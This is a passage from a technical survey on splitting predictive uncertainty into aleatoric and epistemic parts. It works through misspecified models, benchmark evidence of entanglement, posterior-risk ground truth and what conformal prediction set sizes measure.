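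Some of the parameter variation that a richer posterior covers has no effect on predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* shows that substantial uncertainty of this kind can remain even when the data fully determine the function. A richer posterior therefore improves the epistemic estimate only if it adds parameter settings that produce different predictions.

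## What happens to the split when the model is wrong?

When the hypothesis space doesn't contain the true model, even an exact posterior can concentrate on models that share an error. That error doesn't show up as disagreement between the models, and if the noise level is estimated from the residuals, the error is included in the aleatoric uncertainty.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose outcomes follow y = x² plus noise with a variance of 0.01, and x is uniform on [−1, 1]. A modeler fits a straight line with constant Gaussian noise and estimates the noise variance from the same data. With plenty of data, the result follows from a few averages:

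1. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best line has no slope.
2. The best flat line lies at the average of x², which is 1/3.
3. The squared distance between the curve and this line averages 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089.
4. The fitted noise variance is the average squared residual, 0.089 + 0.010 = 0.099.

The posterior variance of the line's height at x is about 0.099(1 + 3x²)/n, which averages 0.0002 over x with 1,000 examples. The variance split therefore gives 0.099 as aleatoric and 0.0002 as epistemic, but 90% of the aleatoric figure is model error that adding an x² term would remove.

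At individual inputs, even the total is wrong:

| x | True noise variance | Squared error of the line | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.58 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.444 | 0.099 | 0.0004 |

### Why the fitted variance absorbs the error

Let f(x) be the true mean, f̂(x) the fitted mean and σ² the noise variance at x. The loss that Kendall and Gal used is lowest when the fitted variance equals the average squared residual. A new outcome is y = f + ε, where the noise ε averages zero, so

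E[(y − f̂)²] = (f − f̂)² + 2(f − f̂)E[ε] + E[ε²] = (f − f̂)² + σ²

When the model is wrong, the fitted variance is the true noise variance plus the squared bias. *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) derives this for neural networks that predict their own noise level. For linear regression, *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) splits the residual into nonlinearity and noise and shows that the two are uncorrelated for any data distribution.

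A more flexible noise model doesn't fix the split. If the modeler keeps the flat line but lets the variance depend on x, the fitted variance becomes 0.121 at x = 0, 0.010 at x = 0.58 and 0.454 at x = 1. The total is now right at every input, but the fitted noise still includes all the model error.

When the model underfits, its bias inflates the aleatoric estimate. The derivation assumes that the fitted mean doesn't depend on the noise in the training outcomes. A network that memorizes those outcomes violates this assumption. Its training residuals are very small, so it will underestimate the noise.

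The same thing happens in classification. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that approximation error shows up as aleatoric uncertainty in ensembles of overly simple classifiers. Suppose a label is 1 exactly when two yes-or-no features differ, and all four combinations are equally common. The best linear classifier gives each label a probability of 1/2 for every combination. With enough data, every member of an ensemble does the same, so the entropy split gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, even though the features fully determine the label.

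### Why the posterior settles on a wrong model

Bayes' rule compares the models in the hypothesis space only with each other. Suppose two of them are flat lines, at 1/3 and 0.4, both with a noise variance of 0.099. Each observation favors the first by 0.022 nats on average, the difference between their KL divergences from the truth. At that rate, starting from even odds, the odds in favor of the first are about 9 to 1 after 100 observations and 6 billion to 1 after 1,000. The first line gains this weight because it is slightly better than the second, even though it is a poor model too.

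*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that when the hypothesis space excludes the truth, the posterior concentrates near the model in that space with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, provided that the prior gives enough weight to that model's neighborhood and the space is not too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that the usual requirement on the prior is not sufficient by itself in this case.

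*The Bayesian Way* (2025) also requires a single closest model when the list of candidates is finite. Suppose a gambler tosses a fair coin but considers only a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. Both are equally far from the truth, so her odds depend on the random surplus of heads or tails. After 10,000 tosses, she is more likely than not to favor one of them by over a billion to one. Her estimate of epistemic uncertainty would then be practically zero, even though chance determined which wrong answer she believed.

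The posterior of a misspecified model can also have the wrong width as it shrinks. In the straight-line example, the posterior variance of the slope is about 0.30/n, but the variance of the fitted slope across datasets is 0.45/n. Buja and colleagues show that resampling whole data points, as a bootstrap does, gives the correct variance in large samples. In their regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, bootstrap standard errors were between 0.61 and 1.80 times the usual ones. But the corrected variance also goes to zero as data accumulate, so a bootstrap can correct the variance without detecting the bias.

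### The same mislabeling in flexible networks

Jiménez and colleagues argue that estimation bias has the same effect even when the model can represent the true function, as a neural network can with x². Early stopping, dropout and penalties on large weights keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. They reduce the scatter among fits, which lowers the epistemic estimate, but they also move the average fit away from the truth, which raises the aleatoric estimate.

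The artificial regression problem used to measure the missing variance also shows this effect. The true curve is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) for x between 0 and 1, and the noise variance is x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven cycles while the noise variance stays below 0.03. A sound split would therefore show mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right, where the curve is smooth and the noise is larger.

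On the left, the deep ensemble failed to follow the oscillations. Its aleatoric estimate there was far above the true noise, while its epistemic estimate stayed low. Increasing the training set from 50 to 500 examples improved the noise estimates on the right, but those on the left remained too high.

Averaged over all test inputs, the ensemble's epistemic variance was also smaller than its squared error relative to the true curve. With 100 examples, the ensemble missed the curve by 0.147 on average, so its squared error averaged at least 0.022, about three times its epistemic variance of 0.007. With 500 examples, the squared error averaged at least 0.010 and the epistemic variance was 0.004. The variance that ensembles miss can't account for all of this gap, because even across the 200 reference networks, the variance shrank with more data while a large bias remained on the left.

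Jiménez and colleagues blame regularization but did not vary it. Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*, using networks that generate an outcome by moving a random starting value along a learned velocity field. The target was the sum of a slow and a fast sine wave, plus noise. They smoothed the velocity field in three ways: by stopping training early, by penalizing rapid changes in the field as the input varies, and by replacing the network with a penalized kernel regression. In each case, the average learned variance fell steadily as they reduced the smoothing. Across all the functions and methods they tested, the excess variance and the squared bias had a correlation of 0.85.

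Sharma and colleagues explain this with an idealized model in which smoothing makes the output at one input a mixture of the true distributions at nearby inputs. The variance of a mixture includes the differences between the means of its parts. They prove that in this model, the learned variance is on average at least the true noise plus the squared bias. The theorem does not cover arbitrary network training, and the experiments concern one family of models, but the experiments provide the missing evidence that changing the amount of smoothing changes the apparent noise.

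The size of the effect in practice is less clear. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on 1% of the trips in the New York taxi data. Its aleatoric estimates averaged 0.1222, compared with 0.1218 for networks trained on all the trips. The gap was wider where predictions were less accurate, but negligible on average. This comparison can't rule out a larger bias, because the reference networks may share errors with the ensemble.

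### Earlier work on misspecified networks

Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues studied a case in which the fitted mean is right but the shape of the distribution is wrong (*Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, 2021). Their data had two separate clusters of outcomes, like the steering angles of drivers at a fork in the road. A network with Gaussian output predicts the average of the two, which would steer the car between the lanes. When they applied Bayesian inference to a network with fixed Gaussian noise, its epistemic uncertainty estimate vanished within the range of the training data, because the network had correctly learned the mean.

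When a model has the correct mean but the wrong distribution shape, the squared bias is zero, so the variance formula doesn't reveal the error. Suppose outcomes cluster around −1 and +1 with equal probability, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best Gaussian has the correct mean of 0 and the correct variance of 1.01, but its density is highest at 0, where outcomes almost never occur. Its entropy exceeds the true entropy by 2.3 bits, which the entropy split would count as aleatoric uncertainty.

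### Is the error irreducible for that model?

A defender of the split can reply that more data won't make a straight line fit a curve, so the error is irreducible for someone committed to straight lines. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition supports this reply because it depends on what the modeler can do. The definition of reducible uncertainty by Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues also supports it, because it holds the learning method fixed. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) instead calls such error "systematic" epistemic uncertainty, which persists until someone corrects the modeling assumptions.

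For some decisions, the label makes no difference. If the modeler must keep the straight line and is deciding whether to double the 1,000 examples, the low epistemic estimate correctly indicates that more data would help little, since doubling them would lower the expected squared error by only about 0.0001. Someone who needs only intervals that are right on average can also ignore the label, because conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage even with the flat line. Sharma and colleagues found that intervals taken directly from their flow models had close to the intended coverage until the models began to overfit, but they have no proof that this must happen.

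The label matters to someone who can change the model. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) describes a choice between collecting more examples where they are scarce and reducing aleatoric uncertainty, for example by adding informative features or cleaning labels. A modeler who attributes the expected squared error of 0.099 to noise might buy a better sensor or look for a second measurement. Neither is necessary, because adding the square of the existing measurement to the model cuts that error to 0.010.

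The reply is weaker for neural networks, because the functions they can learn depend on how much data they have. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *DEUP* that new examples in a region with large bias can reduce that bias. In the regression problem of Jiménez and colleagues, the ensemble's average error fell from 0.147 to 0.100 when the training set grew from 100 to 500 examples. More data alone therefore reduced some of the error that the split had counted as noise. A learner that chose new examples by their estimated epistemic uncertainty would probably have chosen few from the left side, where the curve was hardest to learn.

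### Detecting and removing the error

One could add a third term for bias to the split, but would still have to estimate it. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on wind power forecasting, includes such a term but does not estimate it.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge. The overall error is not enough to reveal bias in the straight-line example, because the average squared error on new data is 0.099, exactly equal to the fitted noise variance. The modeler has to compare residuals at similar inputs. Among 1,000 held-out examples, about 50 have x within 0.05 of either end, and their residuals average 0.62 with a standard error of about 0.015, which noise cannot explain. This check uses data that could have gone into training, and with hundreds of features it may be unclear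 which inputs to group together. Jiménez and colleagues also advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, but this is unsafe for methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which produced estimates that were far too high in their own experiments.

A larger model class can remove the bias. For the parabola this takes one extra parameter, but in general Kato and colleagues describe a trade-off, because the best model is harder to find in a larger space and the fits vary more. Cervera and colleagues recommend flexible output distributions for regression, but warn that these need more memory and computation and probably more data.

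Zhang and colleagues keep the fitted mean and try to remove the noise from the observations. The basic form of their method reduces the overestimate by the square of the average error. The flat line's errors average zero, so its noise estimate would stay at 0.099.

Another option is to widen the posterior. Swinburne and Perez (2024) do this in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, for models that approximate nearly noiseless physics simulations, where misspecification is the main source of error. For each training point, they find the best model that passes exactly through it, then build the distribution over parameters from these fits. For the parabola without noise, the best line through (1, 1) is ½ + ½x and the best line through (0, 0) is flat at zero. At x = 1 these lines predict 1 and 0, which restores the disagreement that the ordinary posterior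 lost. For linear models, the method roughly doubles the computation needed for training. It requires low noise, because forcing lines through noisy points would make the noise look like model error.

Lahlou and colleagues instead predict the error directly. Their target is the excess risk, the expected loss at an input minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve there. For squared loss this is (f − f̂)², so it includes bias as well as the effects of limited data. With a fixed training set, the method has four steps:

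1. Train the main model.
2. Record its loss on each held-out example.
3. Train a second model to predict this loss from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty.

The second model should learn an expected loss of 0.454 for the flat line at x = 1. Subtracting the true noise of 0.010 leaves the correct excess risk of 0.444. But the noise estimate has to come from a source other than the flat line. If the modeler subtracted the line's own noise estimate of 0.099, the estimated excess risk would average zero over all inputs and be negative at x = 0.58.

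Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating the noise by measuring the outcome several times at the same input, or by using the known error of an instrument. If neither is possible, they set the noise to zero and treat the predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This preserves the ranking of inputs only if the noise is about the same everywhere. In the regression problem of Jiménez and colleagues, the noise variance approaches 1 on the right, while predicting zero for a full sine wave on the left gives an average squared error of only 0.5. The predicted loss could therefore lead a learner to favor the noisy region.

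The method did well in tests where noise was absent or probably minor. On a noiseless ten-dimensional optimization problem, it consistently found the global maximum, while a standard Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of smooth functions, got stuck at lower peaks. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and shown pictures of house numbers, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble. Training took about as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks. When the main model keeps learning, its old errors go out of date, so the second model also needs inputs that describe the current training data, such as how densely they cover the region. Lahlou and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the noise when repeated measurements are impossible remains an open problem.

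## How can a claimed separation be tested, and what do the tests show?

A claimed separation is hard to check on real data because a dataset usually contains only one outcome per input. We cannot tell from one diagnosis whether a patient's true probability of disease was 0.6 or 0.99, and without that probability we cannot compute the patient's aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is even harder to observe because it depends on which other distributions the training data left plausible.

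### What passing each kind of test proves

Researchers test a claimed separation in three ways. One is to give each estimate a proxy task that it should do well if it measures the right thing. Epistemic estimates should flag out-of-distribution inputs (a contested proxy), and aleatoric estimates should be high where human annotators disagree about the label. Success shows that an estimate is useful for the task, but not that it isolates one kind of uncertainty. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) points out that total uncertainty rises with either source, so it can pass both tests without separating anything.

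Another test is to measure the correlation between the two estimates, which requires no ground truth. If they always rise and fall together, the second adds nothing to the first. But a low correlation is weak evidence of separation, since two sets of random numbers would also have one. A high correlation may be correct if, for example, ambiguous photographs are also rare in the training set. The true uncertainties are then correlated, and de Jong and colleagues argue that accurate estimates must be too.

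The remaining option is synthetic data, where the experimenter chooses the true function and the noise, and so can compare each estimate with the right answer. Passing this test proves accuracy only for the kinds of function and noise the experimenter chose.

### Entanglement on ImageNet

*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo, 2022), an early comparison of methods, reported that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates interact. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) made this entanglement prominent. It reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy identity gives both an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate for each image.

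On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across all twelve methods. A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates rank the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The proxy tasks also suggested that the estimates don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric estimates were almost always better than epistemic ones at detecting artificially corrupted images, while epistemic estimates did notably well at predicting where annotators disagreed.

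Some of the correlation is real, because ImageNet has fewer training images in regions where labels are ambiguous. To measure this part, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric estimate with the entropy of the annotators' labels. Its correlation with the models' epistemic uncertainty was at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the decomposition formulas. That figure is probably too low to be an upper bound on the real correlation, because a few votes per image give only a rough entropy, the epistemic values are unverified, and errors in either usually pull a correlation toward zero. Even so, the true uncertainties would have to be almost perfectly correlated to justify correlations near 0.99 between the estimates.

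They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features inside the network lie from those typical of the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was the best detector of corrupted images and was unrelated to annotator disagreement. However, it had been fitted on images with the same corruptions at the same severity, and it was no longer the best at the next severity level. The low correlation shows that scores taken from different parts of a network can be nearly unrelated, but not that either is accurate.

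Small ensembles cannot produce every combination of the two estimates. This limit might also contribute to entanglement, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. When Christensen and colleagues enlarged their ensembles, entanglement showed no clear trend, though both estimates became better at detecting unfamiliar classes.

### Changing one source at a time

Experimenters who don't know the true uncertainties can still alter one of them and see which estimate changes. De Jong and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. They retrained models on 1% to 100% of the data, which should lower epistemic uncertainty as the amount of data increases and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. They also shuffled 0% to 100% of the labels, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and have little effect on epistemic uncertainty.

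With the entropy split, the epistemic estimate fell as the data grew, as it should. But the aleatoric estimate also changed, and on CIFAR-10 it usually rose. In Wimmer and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate instead fell sharply. Training length may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on smaller subsets, and a network that sees a few photographs many times can memorize their labels and become overconfident. In both experiments, the aleatoric estimate, which is supposed to measure irreducible noise, depended on the amount of data.

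Shuffling labels left the entropy-based epistemic estimate fairly flat until the labels became meaningless. An alternative split, which applies the variance formula to the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, did worse because both of its estimates rose. On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate of a deep ensemble trained from scratch passed both tests, but its aleatoric estimate still responded to the amount of data. This qualifies the result of Mucsányi and colleagues, since an epistemic estimate can respond to the right cause and still correlate with the aleatoric estimate across images.

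The label-shuffling test assumes that noise does not change the true epistemic uncertainty. This is roughly true for the mutual information of the gambler's coin, which hardly depends on the coin's bias after many tosses, but false for the variance of a numerical prediction. The average of n outcomes with noise variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n, so doubling the noise variance doubles the epistemic variance, and a perfect estimate would fail the test.

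### A measure based on performance

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) studied medical image segmentation, which labels every pixel, for example as tumor or healthy tissue. They judged entanglement by which uncertainty estimate does each job better. Their three datasets cover lung nodules, tumors of the nose and throat, and the optic disc and cup of the eye, with outlines drawn by four or five specialists per image. They combined four ways of modeling noise with five ways of handling epistemic uncertainty, one of which was to leave it out, and 19 of the combinations were valid.

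For each task, theory designates one estimate as the right one: epistemic for detecting out-of-distribution images, aleatoric for predicting disagreement among specialists, and total for calibration. If U_c is the performance of the right estimate and U_i that of the wrong one, their measure is

Δ = (arctan(U_c/U_i) − π/4)/(π/4)

with the sign reversed when lower scores are better. It is zero when the two perform equally and positive when the right one wins. Suppose the epistemic estimate ranks an out-of-distribution image above an ordinary one 80% of the time, and the aleatoric estimate does so 60% of the time. Then Δ is 0.18, and if the figures were swapped it would be −0.18. The full range is −1 to 1, but on this task two scores at least as good as chance can't produce a value beyond ±0.41.

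The right estimate performed best for most models and tasks, a better result than on ImageNet. Ensembles of five ordinary networks had the best average rank for Δ on all three datasets. They also had the best average performance on the tumor and eye images, and on the lung images only ensembles of diffusion models, which generate several plausible outlines, did better. There were still signs of leakage, since among models without an ensemble, success at detecting out-of-distribution images depended partly on how the model represented noise. In every model with an epistemic component, the average epistemic estimate was also less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, so total uncertainty added little to the aleatoric estimate.

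Christensen and colleagues caution that Δ doesn't measure statistical dependence and that the task or the model's size can affect it. Δ can also be positive despite considerable leakage, because an epistemic estimate contaminated with noise can still outperform the aleatoric one.

### Posterior risk

None of these tests gives a value that the epistemic estimate should equal. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) provides one for problems where the experimenter draws the true function from a known prior. Conditioning that prior on the training data gives the reference posterior, which is the correct distribution over functions that could have produced the data and does not depend on the method being tested.

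The posterior risk at an input x is the expected loss of the deployed prediction â(x) when the true function is a draw from the reference posterior. For squared loss it has three parts:

posterior risk = E[σ²(x)] + Var[f(x)] + (â(x) − m(x))²

Here f(x) is the true mean outcome, σ²(x) is the noise variance, and m(x) is the average of f(x) over the reference posterior, which is the best prediction the data allow. The aleatoric uncertainty is the expected noise variance. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of f(x) under the reference posterior plus the squared distance between the deployed prediction and m(x). Wizgall and colleagues call this squared distance the deployment gap. The two variance terms come from the law of total variance again, applied to the reference posterior, and the gap is the extra loss from predicting anything other than m(x).

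Suppose a machine makes coins of every bias equally often, and one of them lands heads eight times in ten tosses. The best prediction for the next toss is 3/4, with an expected noise of 0.173 and a spread of 0.014. A gambler who is certain the coin is fair predicts 1/2, which adds a gap of 0.0625 and brings the posterior risk to 0.25. Her certainty makes her epistemic estimate zero, but the correct value is 0.077, the sum of the spread and the gap.

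Two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty leave out part of this. Posterior variance includes the spread but not the gap, so it would miss most of the stubborn gambler's error. Pointwise excess risk, which Lahlou and colleagues estimate, includes only the squared distance between the prediction and the true function. If the coin is fair, her excess risk is zero, even though eight heads in ten tosses gave her good reason to doubt her prediction.

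### Seventeen methods against known answers

Wizgall and colleagues built their test problems from 13 real tabular datasets, including measurements of wine, concrete and diamonds. They kept the inputs and generated new outcomes:

1. Draw a true function from one of three priors: a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 decision trees, or a small neural network with random weights.
2. Add noise in one of four patterns. It is constant, rises steadily, peaks in two regions or jumps at a boundary.
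3. Choose training inputs that either cover the whole input space or leave out its outermost fifth.
4. Condition the same prior on the training data and store 1,000 draws from the reference posterior.

This gives 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds. In a basic check, the reference posteriors' 90% intervals contained the true function about 90% of the time for all three priors. Wizgall and colleagues tuned the 17 methods on how well their total variance predicted held-out outcomes, so the tuning did not select for a correct split. They then computed the rank correlation between each estimate and the true value across inputs.

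The methods' average correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, so even the best method ordered the inputs by epistemic uncertainty only moderately well. VLGP and SNGP-Het had the highest correlations for both. VLGP uses separate Gaussian processes for the mean and the noise. SNGP-Het constrains the layers of a neural network so that inputs far apart stay far apart in the network's features, and places an approximate Gaussian process on top.

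Every method's epistemic estimate matched the posterior variance better than it matched the full epistemic term. The methods were therefore estimating the spread of plausible functions but not their own predictors' errors, a weakness also found in straight-line fits and regularized networks. The estimates matched pointwise excess risk poorly, but this is weaker evidence against them, because a single realized error depends partly on chance and even a perfect estimate would not match it closely.

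The method of Lahlou and colleagues, which predicts the error directly and so should include the gap, was one of the two worst. The benchmark provides only one outcome per input, so Wizgall and colleagues gave this method a single noise estimate for all inputs. Three of the four noise patterns vary across inputs, and that variation ends up in the predicted error. The poor result probably reflects the lack of a noise estimate for each input more than a flaw in predicting error directly.

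Known answers also improve the correlation test. Wizgall and colleagues define excess entanglement as the correlation between a method's two estimates minus the correlation between the true values. A selection of their results shows that the choice of epistemic target matters:

| Method | Correlation between estimates | Excess, true value = spread | Excess, true value = spread + gap |
|---|---|---|---|
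| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

The true noise and the true spread had a correlation of 0.42, partly because noisy outcomes reveal less about the function. Most methods were hardly more entangled than the truth when measured against the spread. VLGP was one of the two most accurate methods but had more excess entanglement than the deep ensemble, so low excess does not imply accuracy.

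Evidential methods train a single model to output the parameters of a second-order distribution. Their entanglement has a mathematical cause. If T is the total variance, the version tested here reports

aleatoric = T · ν/(1 + ν)

epistemic = T/(1 + ν)

where ν is one of the learned parameters. With a total of 6, ν = 2 gives a split of 4 and 2, while ν = 0.5 gives 2 and 4. Both can produce exactly the same predictive distribution, so the fit to the data determines the total but not the split. In the boosted trees, ν varied too little to change the order of the inputs, and both estimates ranked them identically.

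The deep ensemble's correlation of 0.36 is far below the values on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because the tasks and measures differ, but part of the reason may be how a network produces its outputs. A classifier's two estimates come from the same probabilities, whereas a regression network can output its mean and its noise separately. When Wizgall and colleagues used an output format in which the mean is a product involving the noise variance, the correlation rose to 0.53 for the ensemble but did not rise for dropout.

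Applying the constraint from SNGP-Het to other networks raised the correlation with the full epistemic term by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that use a single network's features. Strong weight decay, a conventional penalty on large weights, achieved at most about half of that gain. The constraint did not help deep ensembles or dropout, whose estimates come from disagreement among multiple predictions.

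### How far the known answers reach

The right answers in this benchmark depend on the prior that generated the functions. Methods based on decision trees ranked about four places higher when the true function was a sum of trees, but the three best and two worst methods were the same under all three priors. The neural-network prior had only 50 hidden units because exact inference for larger networks takes too much compute. Wizgall and colleagues note that the small network may favor smoother functions than a larger one would produce.

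The reference posterior also treats the noise level as known. A real learner has to estimate it, which adds epistemic uncertainty that the benchmark's target leaves out. VLGP includes this uncertainty in its aleatoric estimate, and Wizgall and colleagues suggest this may explain some of its excess entanglement.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of an estimate. An ensemble that understated epistemic uncertainty by the same large factor at every input could still score a perfect 1. This matters when deciding whether the uncertainty is small enough to act on. All the tasks are tabular regression with at most 4,771 training examples, so the rankings may not carry over to image classifiers, where Mucsányi and colleagues found the strongest entanglement.

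## What does the size of a conformal prediction set measure?

Conformal methods don't split uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, so these tests of separation don't apply to them. A prediction set may be large only because the model does badly on other inputs, even though people read a large set as a sign of uncertainty about the input it was built for.

### One threshold for every input

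Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, trace how the two sources enter a conformal interval. Suppose y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise, and let δ(x) = f(x) − f̂(x) be the model's error at x. The usual conformity score for numerical outcomes is the residual, the distance between the outcome and the prediction:

R = |y − f̂(x)| = |ε + δ(x)|

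If the model is perfect at x, the residual there comes only from noise. If there is no noise, it always equals |δ(x)|. But split conformal prediction pools the residuals from all calibration inputs before it sets a threshold. With a large calibration set, the threshold q solves

average over x of P(|ε + δ(x)| ≤ q | x) = 1 − α

Noise and model error appear only inside this average, so q can't reveal which of them will make a future residual large.

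Take a target of 90% and two equally common kinds of input. At the first kind, the noise is uniform on [−2, 2] and the model is exactly right. At the second kind there is no noise, but the model is off by 1.5. For q between 1.5 and 2, a residual of the first kind is at most q with probability q/2, and one of the second kind always is, so

½ · q/2 + ½ · 1 = 0.9

and q = 1.6. The interval is f̂(x) ± 1.6 everywhere. It contains the outcome 80% of the time at the noisy inputs and 100% of the time at the noiseless ones, which averages to 90%.

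All the uncertainty is aleatoric at the first kind of input and epistemic at the second, yet the intervals have the same width. Changing one ingredient at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Interval | Coverage, noisy inputs | Coverage, noiseless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±1.6 | 80% | 100% |
| The error at the noiseless inputs disappears | ±1.6 | 80% | 100% |
| The noise doubles, to [−4, 4] | ±3.2 | 80% | 100% |
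| The model is also off by 1.5 at the noisy inputs | ±2.7 | 80% | 100% |

Removing the model's error on the noiseless half of the inputs leaves the conformal interval unchanged, because the residuals there were already below the threshold that sets its width. If the model made the same error on the noisy inputs instead, every interval would be more than two thirds wider. Doubling the noise on the noisy inputs also doubles the interval width at the noiseless inputs, even though neither the noise nor the model's error has changed there.

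Sale and colleagues identify one case in which the width is right at each input. If the noise has the same distribution everywhere and the model error is constant, the pooled residuals have the same distribution as the residuals at any single input, so the intervals have conditional coverage. Even then, the width doesn't separate noise from model error. A 90% interval of ±1.8 could result from noise uniform on [−2, 2] and a perfect model, or from no noise and a constant error of 1.8.

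### What average coverage can hide

Now suppose the model is off by 5 at 2% of the inputs, again without noise, and the other 98% are split equally between the two original kinds. The equation becomes 0.49 · q/2 + 0.49 = 0.9, so q is about 1.67. Coverage is 84% at the noisy inputs, 100% where the error is 1.5, and zero where the error is 5, because the inputs with the worst predictions get intervals no wider than the others. Their coverage stays at zero until the target passes 98%, when q jumps to 5 and every interval becomes ±5.

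The flat line fitted to a parabola behaves similarly. Without noise, the 90% interval around the line would be ±0.48. It would contain every outcome for x between −0.9 and 0.9, and none outside that range.

Average coverage holds despite any of these errors, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. However, the intervals do not stay narrow, and coverage does not hold at every input. An interval's width does not show whether its input belongs to the 2%.

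### Dividing residuals by the noise

An obvious repair is to divide each residual by the local noise level σ(x). Sale and colleagues argue that if σ(x) is correct and the model error is constant, the scaled residuals have essentially the same distribution everywhere. The algebra doesn't support this in general. Write the noise as ε = σ(x)z, where z has the same distribution at every input. The scaled residual is then

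|ε + δ(x)| / σ(x) = |z + δ(x)/σ(x)|

The distribution of the scaled residuals still depends on x through the ratio of model error to noise, so it is the same at every x only if the error is zero or proportional to the noise. The published derivation also replaces |ε + δ|, where ε is the noise and δ is the model error, with |ε| + |δ|. The second expression is larger whenever noise and error have opposite signs, so the derivation understates how often a residual stays below a threshold.

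For example, let the noise be uniform on [−1, 1] at half the inputs and on [−4, 4] at the other half, with a model error of 1 everywhere. Dividing the residuals by 1 and 4 respectively gives a 90% threshold of 1.6. The intervals are then ±1.6 at the low-noise inputs, with 80% coverage, and ±6.4 at the high-noise inputs, with 100% coverage. Unscaled residuals would give ±3.4 everywhere, with 100% coverage at the low-noise inputs and 80% at the high-noise ones. Scaling has only moved the shortfall to the low-noise inputs, where the same model error is larger relative to the noise. With no model error, scaling would give intervals of ±0.9 and ±3.6, each with 90% coverage.

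In practice, a σ(x) learned from residuals also captures the model's squared bias, so the intervals widen where the model is wrong, but the extra width is attributed to noise. To adapt to model error deliberately, the score needs a separate estimate of that error.

### Set size as information

For classification, there is a more formal account of set size. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, start from the decision-theoretic idea that uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action. Here the action is to choose a set Γ of labels, and the loss is

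|Γ| + (1/λ) · 1(y ∉ Γ)

Each label in the set costs one unit, and leaving out the true label costs 1/λ units. Including a label with probability p(y) therefore costs 1 and saves p(y)/λ on average, so the best set contains every label with p(y) ≥ λ. A conformal set has this same form when the score depends only on the label's predicted probability. The expected loss of the best set, which Zhang and Bates call conformal entropy, is

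H_λ = Σ min(1, p(y)/λ)

Each value of λ gives a different measure, H_λ, and the average of H_λ over λ from 0 to 1 is one plus the Shannon entropy in nats. For a fair coin, H_λ is 2 up to λ = ½ and 1/λ after that, so the average is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69.

An identity in their proof rearranges into what looks like a split of set size into noise and model error:

average set size = H_λ + D − (miscoverage)/λ

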